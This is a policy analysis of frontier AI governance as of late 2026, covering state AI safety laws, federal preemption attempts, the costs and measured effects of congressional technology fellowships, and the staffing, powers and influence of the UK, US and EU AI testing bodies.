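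Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology vendor. The vendor also reports an objection from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) that no credible body of independent auditors exists yet. The audits don't start until 2028, which leaves some time for one to form.

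All three laws use the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue.

| Law | Signed | State body in charge of reports or administration | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Office of Emergency Services | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72-hour incident reports, power to write further rules |
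| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Annual independent audit from 2028 |

New York and Illinois both cap penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that earns billions, the embarrassment of a public case may matter more than the fine.

Wiener's concessions in California therefore hurt the effort in New York, where Hochul could present the weaker law as a reasonable compromise. Bores argued afterwards that his law had at least proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", and the example of Illinois supports his claim.

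### The federal attempts to override state laws

The first attempt was the ten-year moratorium that the Senate struck from a federal budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. It would have had the most legal force because, as a federal statute, it would have bound every state.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband programme. The order binds federal officials but doesn't cancel any state law. The task force would have to win in court to do that. California and New York could be prime targets for a legal challenge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The loss of broadband money is a more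 immediate threat, especially to a poor rural state.

The White House's legislative framework of 20 March 2026 is only a request that Congress override state AI laws, including those on AI development, so it has no legal force.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement's reasoning, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The proposal is not binding, and even a final statement would mainly set out how the FTC reads the law, and a court could disagree. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI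 Laws* (2026).

A legal threat can still influence a legislature before any judge rules on it, and Colorado rewrote its law while lawsuits against it were pending. A federal statute is the dependable way to override state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the main candidate, and Trahan is rewriting its preemption clause to set a minimum standard that states can exceed.

### The argument over a patchwork

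CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues that companies working nationwide need one set of rules. His main example comes from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers also fears that states will define AI products differently. He thinks small businesses would suffer most and that some services might leave the strictest states.

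CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion. In November 2025 he counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures that year and 131 that had become law. Broadband Breakfast points out that about $561 billion of the savings is extra tax revenue. To get that figure, Wagener has to assume that state laws slow AI adoption, that preemption would speed it up, and that faster adoption would raise productivity and therefore tax receipts. If preemption had no effect on adoption, about $39 billion of the savings would remain.

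The estimate is also a poor guide to the cost of frontier AI laws. When Wagener made it, SB 53 was the only such law a governor had signed. Most of the bills he counted must have dealt with other subjects, such as deepfakes or chatbots, and affected far more companies. A firm with $500 million in revenue can afford to send similar reports to three state offices.

The three frontier laws do not appear to conflict directly. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and an audit for Illinois breaks no rule in New York. Law firms describe the laws in opposite ways. Levi and colleagues call them part of an "emerging patchwork", while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework". The second description fits better so far, but it would fit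 less well if two states required audits against incompatible standards. That could happen because, as Schruers says, lawmakers haven't settled what an AI audit should measure.

A better argument for national rules is that an AI catastrophe would not stay in one state. Many defenders of state laws accept this. The bipartisan National Governors Association proposed in November that the federal government oversee national and international risks while states govern how people use AI in areas states already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Under that division, the federal government would be mostly responsible for frontier AI. But this argument supports replacing state laws only once Congress has rules to replace them with. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Courts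 could then set aside a state rule only where it directly conflicted with the federal one.

### Have state laws changed anything in Washington?

State laws have at least given Congress some of the wording for a federal bill. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft has the same revenue threshold, and the same casualty and damage figures for catastrophic risk, as New York's law, which took much of its language from California's. This shows that federal drafters found the state approach usable, but they might have written a bill even if the state laws didn't exist. Evidence on whether the rules work will take longer. California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the first Illinois audits will come too late to cite in Congress in 2027.

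Companies do ask for a national standard when states act. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy at the time, endorsed SB 53 and in the same statement called federal standards "essential to avoid a patchwork". But companies may want a different federal law than advocates do. A law that overrode the states and required very little would completely solve the patchwork problem for companies. State laws therefore create pressure for binding federal rules only as long as Congress refuses to grant preemption without them. The 99-to-1 vote was encouraging for advocates because it suggested that companies would have to offer something in exchange for preemption.

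Wiener is the obvious example of a state legislator who moved to Congress. In November 2026 he won the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, who had endorsed his opponent. He wants a strong federal regulator, mandatory testing and audits, and a seat on a select committee on AI if Democrats create one. His campaign received more than $3 million from Public First Action, a pro-regulation group with substantial funding from Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026).

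Scott Wiener's election probably won't change the outcome of a House vote, since Democrats already have many more seats than they need. He could matter more because he knows how to draft and negotiate a frontier AI bill. But new members have little power, and Pho (2026) cautions in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* that writing California's law doesn't guarantee him any power over AI. He also cared about AI safety before SB 1047 was decided, so crediting the state campaign with all his enthusiasm would ignore a selection effect.

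State action could make Congress less inclined to regulate. If three states already cover every large American developer, a member of Congress with other priorities may see no urgency. At a panel on 1 December, Butler said he did not expect a federal AI bill to become law within a year. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, was not confident that a comprehensive one would pass in that time. Schruers expected some progress but doubted it would be comprehensive.

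### Choosing a state, a sponsor and a price

In California and New York, the governor was the main obstacle to frontier AI legislation, even though Democrats held both the governorship and the legislature. Newsom vetoed one bill, and Hochul insisted on rewriting another. Democrats took full control of six more states in November, Lau and colleagues report, and those states may look easy for the same reason. A practitioner should still find out what the governor would sign before spending a year on the legislature.

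The best statistical evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim's 2025 dissertation on more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Bills were significantly more likely to pass if the sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. Bills with more co-sponsors were also more likely to pass, while bills in states with larger economies were less likely to. Kim found that states rarely copied text from each other's bills, so New York's heavy borrowing from California is unusual. These are correlations across all kinds of AI bills, and a popular bill would attract more co-sponsors anyway, but they are still a reason to prefer a well-connected sponsor to a famous one.

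A bill can stall even when its sponsor belongs to the party that runs the state, as Fiefia's did in Utah. His bill, which was close to SB 53, would have made AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it in 2026 and plans to bring it back in the coming session. Anyone who wants to help him should first find out whose opposition led him to withdraw it and whether that person has changed position.

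Trying to pass similar rules in a Republican state could be worth more than another law in a Democratic one. The 42 Republicans in Congress whose votes could override a veto may take little notice of what California does, but rules adopted by a Republican legislature would be harder for them to dismiss. A fourth Democratic state would be the better choice for someone who mainly wants to bind companies now.

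A good sponsor must also be willing to return with a smaller bill, as Wiener did. Separating provisions that a later legislature could add from those that would be hard to recover helps a sponsor decide what to concede. Illinois, for example, added audits within a year of SB 53. Revenue thresholds have proved more durable, since New York and Illinois both adopted them, and they exempt a very well-funded company with few sales from the heaviest duties. A campaign might therefore give up audits to keep a broader threshold or an office that can write new rules. It should also expect the next governor to treat its compromise as a starting point and ask for more concessions.

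Advocates can accept a federal floor fairly readily because it leaves stronger state laws in force, but a poorly worded one could still override stronger state requirements. Suppose a federal law requires annual audits and incident reports within 15 days, while a state law requires no audits but requires reports within 72 hours. A court that compares the laws as a whole may find the state law weaker and set it aside, including its 72-hour deadline. A clause requiring courts to compare the laws duty by duty would avoid this. Companies would not necessarily have to report twice, since California and New York both let developers meet some reporting duties by following federal rules.

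A federal ceiling would be harder for advocates to accept, but it may be the only version that Republicans and the president would support. Newsom's signing message suggests a minimum condition, which is that federal standards "maintain or exceed" SB 53's protections. Advocates would also have to consider the stronger laws that states might have passed while the ceiling lasted. Fiefia objected to the three-year ceiling in the June draft for this reason, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". A ceiling might still be worth accepting if the federal law added something that no state was likely to pass, such as the power to block the release of a dangerous model, and if the ceiling expired unless Congress voted to renew it.

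## Placing technical staff in legislatures and ministries

A legislator deciding whether to accept a federal limit on how strict state AI laws can be needs someone who can compare the state laws with the federal bill and judge which audits would catch a dangerous model. Few congressional offices employ such a person. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes staff who come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has told them nothing more.

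Fellowships are a common way to place technical staff in government. A nonprofit recruits someone with technical training, pays her for about a year and lends her to a legislator, committee or government department. The host decides what she works on.

### From application to desk

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies with host organisations. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* sets out the timetable for 2027. Candidates had until 30 August 2026 to apply, and selection includes written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. From January to March, fellows train part-time and remotely, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. In April and May they approach possible hosts, with introductions and interview practice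 from Horizon, and most get more than one offer. Placements start around the summer and last a year, with a possible second year. Junior fellows get six months and can go only to think tanks.

TechCongress places people only in Congress. According to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*, the first reviewers read applications without names, and two rounds of interviews follow. Fellows arrive in January and spend three weeks learning about floor procedure, committee jurisdiction and oversight letters, then three more meeting offices that might host them. Senior fellows, who have at least eight years' experience, serve for a year, and early-career fellows leave in the autumn.

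Both timetables are too slow for the main fellowships to put an expert in an office in the weeks after an AI incident. Someone who applied to Horizon in August 2026 will start their placement almost a year later. Horizon has a faster scheme for people with policy experience, but it serves only the executive branch.

TechCongress began with two fellows in 2016 and had placed 140 by February 2026, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). TechCongress's 2026 class had 15 fellows. Horizon counts more than 100 current and former fellows, but most have gone to agencies and think tanks. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

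### The cost of a placement-year

TechCongress (2026) advertised a stipend of $100,600 for senior fellows starting in January 2027, and Horizon has published its salaries for the same year. The table also includes the maximum each programme pays towards benefits, travel, relocation and professional development.

| | Horizon fellow | Horizon senior fellow | TechCongress senior fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
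| Salary or stipend | $130,000 | $190,000 or more | $100,600 |
| Other payments, at most | $23,000 | $23,000 | $13,600 |
| Total for 12 months | $153,000 | $213,000 or more | $114,200 |

These totals leave out the cost of recruiting, selecting and training fellows, the time hosts spend supervising them, and what the fellows would have earned in industry. Horizon spent about $5.2 million in the latest year of tax filings listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, and Longterm Wiki's unofficial page of the same name puts a cohort at 27. That is roughly $194,000 per fellow, though the spending also covers workshops, career services, grants and a second year for some fellows. A reasonable budget for an ordinary placement is probably $150,000 to $200,000.

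The host office pays none of the fellow's salary. This makes fellows attractive to offices with tight budgets, but it also leads to the main ethical objection to these programmes.

### How a fellow might change a vote

A fellow can't vote, so any influence she has on a bill must come through the member she works for. Suppose a lobbyist tells an undecided member of the House Energy and Commerce Committee that nobody knows how to audit a frontier model. A fellow who has tested such models can explain which parts of an audit are routine and which are still guesswork. She can also suggest an independent expert for the member to meet, and draft an amendment that limits the audit to what auditors can do. If the member was hesitating because of the lobbyist's objection, the member may then vote to send the bill to the floor.

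Most of a fellow's work is less direct than this. For *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, Shorr (2018) interviewed ten fellows and seven supervisors. Seven of the fellows had used letters to agencies or companies to influence policy, six had worked on hearings and five had sat in on meetings with visitors, but only two had worked on bills. Shorr thought fellows were especially useful in meetings, where they could tell when a visitor's technical claims were nonsense. TechCongress commissioned the study, which did not set out to look for weaknesses, so it is a better guide to what fellows do than to how much they achieve. TechCongress tells applicants that fellows rarely get a law passed.

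The member may also lack power over the bill. Victoria Houed, whose fellowship was in the House Speaker's office, told Roll Call that a member's leadership rank, committee and seniority matter more than good ideas. Shorr found that seven of the ten host offices had taken a fellow because of their committee work, which is encouraging, but the committee has to be the one handling the bill.

A fellow may work on something other than AI regulation. TechCongress's *Where They're Serving* lists AI among the subjects of nine of its 15 fellows in 2026, but only two of the job descriptions mention governing or regulating it. Lori Trahan, who was writing the FRONTIER Act that year, had a fellow working on consumer protection and privacy. If he had worked on her AI bill, he could have improved the text, but he could hardly have made her more inclined to regulate, because she was already its co-author.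 Other offices that ask for a fellow to work on AI safety are likely to be inclined to regulate already, too.

Most fellows leave after a year. Supervisors told Shorr that fellows could take on serious work within a month or two, but some people he interviewed said fellows hit their stride after a year. By December 2025, 35 of TechCongress's 130 fellows (27%) had become full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). At the current senior rate, TechCongress would spend about $420,000 on fellows for each one who joins the permanent staff, and some of those people might have found a job in Congress anyway.

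Figures for fellows who stay in "public service" or "policy" are much higher, but they cover a broader range of jobs. Horizon's figure of over 90% includes full-time roles in policy as well as government. TechCongress says about a third of its fellows stay in government, another third go to civil society groups or think tanks, and the rest return to industry in more policy-oriented jobs.

One alternative is to train people who already work in Congress. Georgetown University's *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* does this for staff from both parties, and Hammond's think tank runs a similar course for conservatives. These trainees know how their office works and have a job there when the course ends, but a course can't give them experience building or testing models. The American Political Science Association also places outsiders, at a lower price. Its *Prospective Fellow Resources*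 lists a stipend of $66,000 for nine and a half months in 2025–26.

A fellow in a government department may be closer to the decision than one in a legislature. The Examiner mentions a Horizon fellow who studied whether export controls could reduce risks from AI and biology while at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports. The bureau can write export rules under existing law, without needing 60 votes in the Senate. In Britain, where ministers control the parliamentary timetable, a specialist can do more by advising the responsible minister than by working for a backbencher.

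### Experiments on briefings from staff

The best evidence that expertise inside a legislature can change what legislators do comes from bills about veterans. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) reports three field experiments in an unnamed Southern state legislature, where Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, worked for a bipartisan veterans' caucus.

The first covered 76 of the 99 members of the lower house and 16 veterans' bills. He chose four of the bills at random for each legislator and discussed them in a private meeting. A one-page report on each bill explained the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. He made clear that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

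This gave him 1,216 legislator-bill pairs, 304 with a briefing and 912 without. Legislators cosponsored a bill 8.1% of the time without a briefing and 13.5% with one. The 5.4-percentage-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance and amounts to about one extra cosponsor for every 19 times he briefed a legislator on a bill.

Nearly all the gain came from legislators who often cosponsored the same bills as the sponsor. Zelizer could not assign like-mindedness at random, so this pattern is less certain than the overall effect. If it holds for frontier AI, a fellow is more likely to turn a quiet sympathiser into a public supporter than to convert an opponent. She would be most useful in the office of a Republican senator who already worries about catastrophic risk but doubts that the bill would work.

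One of the 16 bills had a serious drafting error, which Zelizer covered in his briefings. Legislators who heard about the error were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill, although its sponsor had corrected it by then. This result rests on one bill that Zelizer singled out afterwards, but it is a warning against expecting technical staff to always support regulation. If a fellow discovers that a frontier AI bill requires an impossible test, she will tell the legislator she works for, and the bill may lose that legislator's vote.

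In the second experiment, a year later, Zelizer briefed legislators on another 16 bills and tested whether the effect spread. Pooling both years, he found that a briefing raised cosponsorship by 4.5 points, while sharing an office with a briefed colleague raised it by 3.5. The officemate effect was 8.6 points on bills that reached the floor and close to zero on bills that died in committee. Legislators seem to consult a colleague when they are about to vote. Members of Congress have separate offices, so a fellow's knowledge would have to spread by some other route, perhaps through committee staff.

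In the same year, a citizen advocate gave other legislators the same information and had no detectable effect (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, *The Limits of Lobbying*, 2023). This result is the strongest experimental evidence for putting an expert on staff instead of sending one to visit.

In Zelizer's third experiment, a bipartisan caucus of first-term legislators chose bills at random to discuss at its meetings. The discussions increased support for those bills, most of all among legislators outside the sponsor's party. If a frontier AI bill needs Republican votes, a fellow who can get members of both parties to discuss it may therefore achieve more than one who only briefs her own boss.

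Applying the five-point figure to Congress would be a mistake. The state legislature had few staff, so a little information helped a lot. No registered lobbyist represented veterans' groups, and five of the six bills from the first experiment that reached a vote passed without a no vote. Zelizer also gave the briefings himself, and another person might have done better or worse. He doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on Obamacare, and as a political issue, frontier AI now resembles Obamacare more than it resembles scholarships for army cadets. However, a fellow has a year and so could have more effect than the single meeting Zelizer tested.

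Zelizer's records also give a rough idea of what happens when a legislature loses expertise. Some years before the experiments, the legislature abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs in a wider reorganisation. The median House member cosponsored 12.5% of veterans' bills in the committee's last two-year assembly and 4.7% in the next one. In the Senate the figure fell from 15.9% to 10.5%. Cosponsorship of other bills did not fall in the same way. A committee also organises hearings and gives its members a reason to care, so lost information may explain only part of the decline. The comparison can't show what one more staff member would add or how much harm high staff turnover does. Shorr describes a fellow whose closest colleague quit, after which the office had the fellow do the colleague's job until it found a replacement. High turnover may therefore give a newcomer unusual responsibility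 while the office loses experience.

### Capacity or inclination

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that Horizon takes no policy positions and lets fellows and hosts set their own agenda. If so, Horizon builds regulatory capacity, and as a side effect could make a government either more or less inclined to regulate. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, counts this in Horizon's favour, arguing that better technical knowledge protects against both too much regulation and too little.

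Founders Pledge interviewed Horizon fellows and other people in US policy, and noted that every fellow had found a placement and that all who had finished the fellowship were still in policy or public service. This is good evidence that Horizon starts careers, but it doesn't show whether any fellow has changed a legislator's mind.

To tell whether a fellow raised a member's inclination to regulate as well as her capacity, someone would have to record the member's position on a particular bill, and her reasons for it, before the fellow arrived. A fellow who adds only capacity will improve the member's letters and amendments without changing her vote. If fellows also raise inclination, members who had cited a technical doubt should later support binding rules more often than similar members without a fellow.

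Most Horizon fellows get several offers, so some offices make an offer and are turned down. Researchers could compare how those offices and the ones the fellows chose later act on AI bills. Both groups sought technical help, so that difference wouldn't bias the comparison, but fellows who worry about AI might still choose more sympathetic offices. The Washington Examiner counted only 15 Horizon fellows in congressional offices, so researchers would need many more placements, or many bills per office, to detect an effect as small as Zelizer's.

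The evidence that fellowships make Congress more inclined to regulate is so far only indirect. The case for funding them to build capacity is much stronger.

### Who pays, and what they might want

Horizon's first funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. Many effective altruists think AI could cause a catastrophe. According to the Examiner, Open Philanthropy gave $2.9 million to start Horizon, and Good Ventures, run by the same couple as Open Philanthropy, gave $11.8 million in 2023.

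Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says it is improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. He describes the arrangement as the AI industry putting its own staff into Congress to help write the rules. The Examiner has almost the opposite worry, that the funders' allies want tighter controls than much of the industry does. Both complaints rest on the sound principle that a legislator's staff should owe nothing to a private party with a stake in the legislation.

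The Examiner's main example is Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana. While hosting a Horizon fellow, his office worked with Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia and China. He then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers offer their best products to American customers before foreign ones. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped. Many senators who worry about China favour such controls without help from a fellow, so the timing is weak evidence of the fellow's influence, though it is also hard for an outsider to rule that influence out.

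Horizon replies that hosts alone direct the fellows' work, that its donors span the political spectrum and that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. Zwetsloot adds that Horizon turns down donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. A source close to the institute told the Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

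This reply addresses the suspicion that funders give fellows orders better than it addresses concerns about recruitment. The effective altruism movement's listing, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, filed the programme under "AI safety & policy", so people who already worry about AI are more likely than others to see it and apply. A donor who wants more such people in Congress doesn't need to give fellows orders. Surveying applicants anonymously about regulation after selection, and publishing the range of their views, would show whether this is a problem.

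TechCongress has stricter written rules on money. According to its *About Us* page, it takes nothing from companies, lets no funder supply more than 25% of its budget and gives funders no say over fellows or host offices. Its donors include the Ford Foundation, which granted it $615,000 in November 2023. The cap stops any one donor from threatening to close the programme, but it offers less protection if several donors want the same thing. The two fellowships are also financially linked, since Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $240,000 from Horizon to TechCongress.

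Disclosure has a similar gap. TechCongress fellows sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest. The statement covers their paid and unpaid activities and their partners' finances. Horizon's donors are harder to trace. Grantable lists $7.5 million in 2024 from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, but both pass on other people's donations, and the filings don't identify the original donors. A programme could close the gap by refusing gifts unless it can publish the original donor's name. Hosts could also name the fellow, and whoever pays her, on any bill or letter she works on.

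Both programmes also place fellows with both parties. In TechCongress's 2026 class, eight fellows worked for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee. This balance is a good defence against the charge of helping one party, but it doesn't answer Stretton's objection, because a funder with views on AI could pursue them through both parties. The balance may also be getting harder to maintain. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks places groups with ties to effective altruism in a "Doomer Industrial Complex". A Republican who hosts a Horizon fellow now takes a political risk, and a federal bill is short of Republican votes.

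These safeguards limit a funder's influence. A funder trying to win over one undecided senator would want to choose the office, the fellow and the subject, and any of those choices would justify the criticism. A funder who respects the separation has to accept that a fellow may spend the year on an unrelated subject such as broadband, or advise her boss to vote against a bill the funder supports.

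Congress could remove the conflict by paying for the expertise itself. TechCongress states this as its aim, and the Hewlett Foundation, another of its donors, says the programme will have succeeded when Congress no longer needs it. Zwetsloot likewise told the Chronicle that government needs its own permanent expertise and that fellowships are too small to supply it. Before placing a second fellow in an office, a programme could therefore reasonably ask whether the office has tried to hire the first.

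## Building expertise inside agencies

An agency that hires its own AI specialists can keep them longer than a fellowship lasts and let them test models directly. This could make a government more inclined to regulate in three ways. Officials who see a model carry out a cyberattack in their own laboratory may worry more than officials who only read about one. When a company says a rule would be unworkable, a minister can ask her own staff whether that is true. Legislators may be more willing to give powers to an agency they think is competent.

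### Why legislators might trust a competent agency

Legislators rarely have the time or knowledge to write every technical detail into a law. They can instead pass a broad law and let an agency write the details, which political scientists call delegation. But the agency may have different goals from the legislators, or may do the job badly.

David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran studied the first risk in *Delegating Powers* (1999), using major American laws from the decades after the Second World War. Congress gave agencies more discretion on complicated subjects, and less when the other party held the presidency. John Huber and Nolan McCarty modelled the second risk in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* (2004). In their model, politicians struggle to get what they want from a weak bureaucracy, because its officials have less reason to follow laws they can't carry out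 well. They also have little incentive to improve it while it is weak, which suggests that someone outside government may have to push for the first improvement.

Neither work shows that a better AI agency would produce an AI law. Epstein and O'Halloran's results are about the policy area and the party in power, not the agency's skill, and Huber and McCarty offer only a theory. Epstein and O'Halloran's study also suggests that a Democratic Congress in 2027 would have reason to withhold power from Trump's Commerce Department, however good its engineers are.

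Some recent laws don't fit the argument well. New York's legislature gave rule-writing powers to an office that the same law created. The EU passed its AI Act before the unit that would supervise the most powerful models had a permanent head. Legislators who want a law enough will evidently delegate to an unproven agency. An agency's competence may matter more to undecided legislators.

Obernolte seems to value competence. He called the American testing centre's evaluations "essential in creating a regulatory toolbox" for existing regulators, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. But he also co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, so he may value the centre because he already wants rules.

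### Three agencies at the end of 2026

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States founded its counterpart in the Commerce Department the same year. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has since renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, and a unit called A3 supervises the most powerful models.

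| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 100 | Probably about 30 | About 145, with 35 to 37 on the most powerful models |
| Annual budget | About £66 million before October's increase | $10 million, plus a loan | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Legal power over developers | None | None | Can demand information, order changes and impose fines |
| Access to models | Voluntary, often before release | Voluntary, often before release | Can demand it |

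The British staff figure comes from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* and the budget from Mint's *AI oversight*. The American staff figure is an inference from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which puts AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* supply the EU figures.

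Congress has given the US centre $10 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a federal technology fund raises this year's total to about $15 million. AISI's budget is about six times that total, and at least eight times the centre's budget without the loan.

The American and EU bodies struggle to match company salaries. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. Dagens PS blames the Commission's rigid pay scales for slow hiring in Brussels. AISI has done better, hiring from technology companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. The head of its red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, took the job instead of one in San Francisco. Ritchie and colleagues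 quote Anthropic's Jack Clark as saying that he had expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, but found that AISI moved as fast as a start-up.

The US centre, CAISI, has good access to models despite its small size. It says it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often remove a model's safeguards before sharing it so that testers can see what it can do. All five leading American developers take part, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware).

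The centre has less control over its own work. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. His successor resigned within months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, and by October it was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) fear that officials could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

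The EU unit has the strongest powers of the three and a large job for its size. It can restrict models, fine their providers, and interview company staff during investigations. One set of its August requests for information concerned safety, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. Dagens PS reports an estimate that supervising the most powerful models will need more than 150 people. Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described 38 "additional" staff, but that is so close to the existing unit's size that they may be the same people.

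### Britain has the testers but no frontier law

Britain's experience suggests that in-house expertise does not reliably lead to regulation. AISI's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, so these findings can reach the Prime Minister directly. Yet nearly three years after AISI opened, the government's September 2026 update on AI listed no bill to regulate frontier AI.

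Ritchie and colleagues suggest Labour ministers feared losing investment, particularly from American companies that could easily go elsewhere. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said some of these companies spent more on innovation than the British state, and that ministers should treat them with "humility". Tests that break a model's safeguards do not reduce the fear of losing investment.

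Kyle's own record doesn't fit the theory well. He called for binding requirements in November 2023, when he was an opposition spokesman and AISI was just opening. As the minister responsible for AISI, he could consult its staff freely, but he left the post in 2025 without introducing a bill. Political incentives seem to have outweighed whatever the staff told him.

In October 2026 Britain moved closer to binding rules. In a speech on the 12th, AI minister Narayan proposed covering AI incidents in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the speech contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

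A week later the government proposed a new clause. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, said it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it more modestly, as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and more detailed rules to follow. The bill was still going through Parliament in late November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

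If Smith's reading is right, this is the closest a British government has come to regulating frontier developers. AISI's advice may have helped, but the incidents of 2026 are a simpler explanation. Years of test results had not led to such a clause, and this one came three months after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. Lord Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, proposed amendments to the same bill that deal with statutory powers for AISI, and Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* also links these to the breach.

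### Looking for a test that changed a decision

Of the published tests, AISI's evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos model is the most likely to have changed an official decision. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI, the only government body outside the US with access, published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. In May, Tom's Hardware reported that Mythos had prompted the Trump administration to consider a mandatory review of models before release. By August the White House had settled on a voluntary framework, which it still hadn't published in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

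The timing is consistent with AISI's findings having led American officials to consider a review, but Anthropic had warned about Mythos before AISI published anything, so the officials already had a reason to consider one. No public account appears to credit AISI's findings with the idea, and the review did not become mandatory. Whether AISI's tests influenced the decision therefore can't be documented.

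The US centre's own tests had less visible effect. Later in 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre, which is part of that department, seems to have run its tests only days before. Transformer reports that the decision came from a struggle among people close to the president, including the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff, and that the tests seem to have had little influence.

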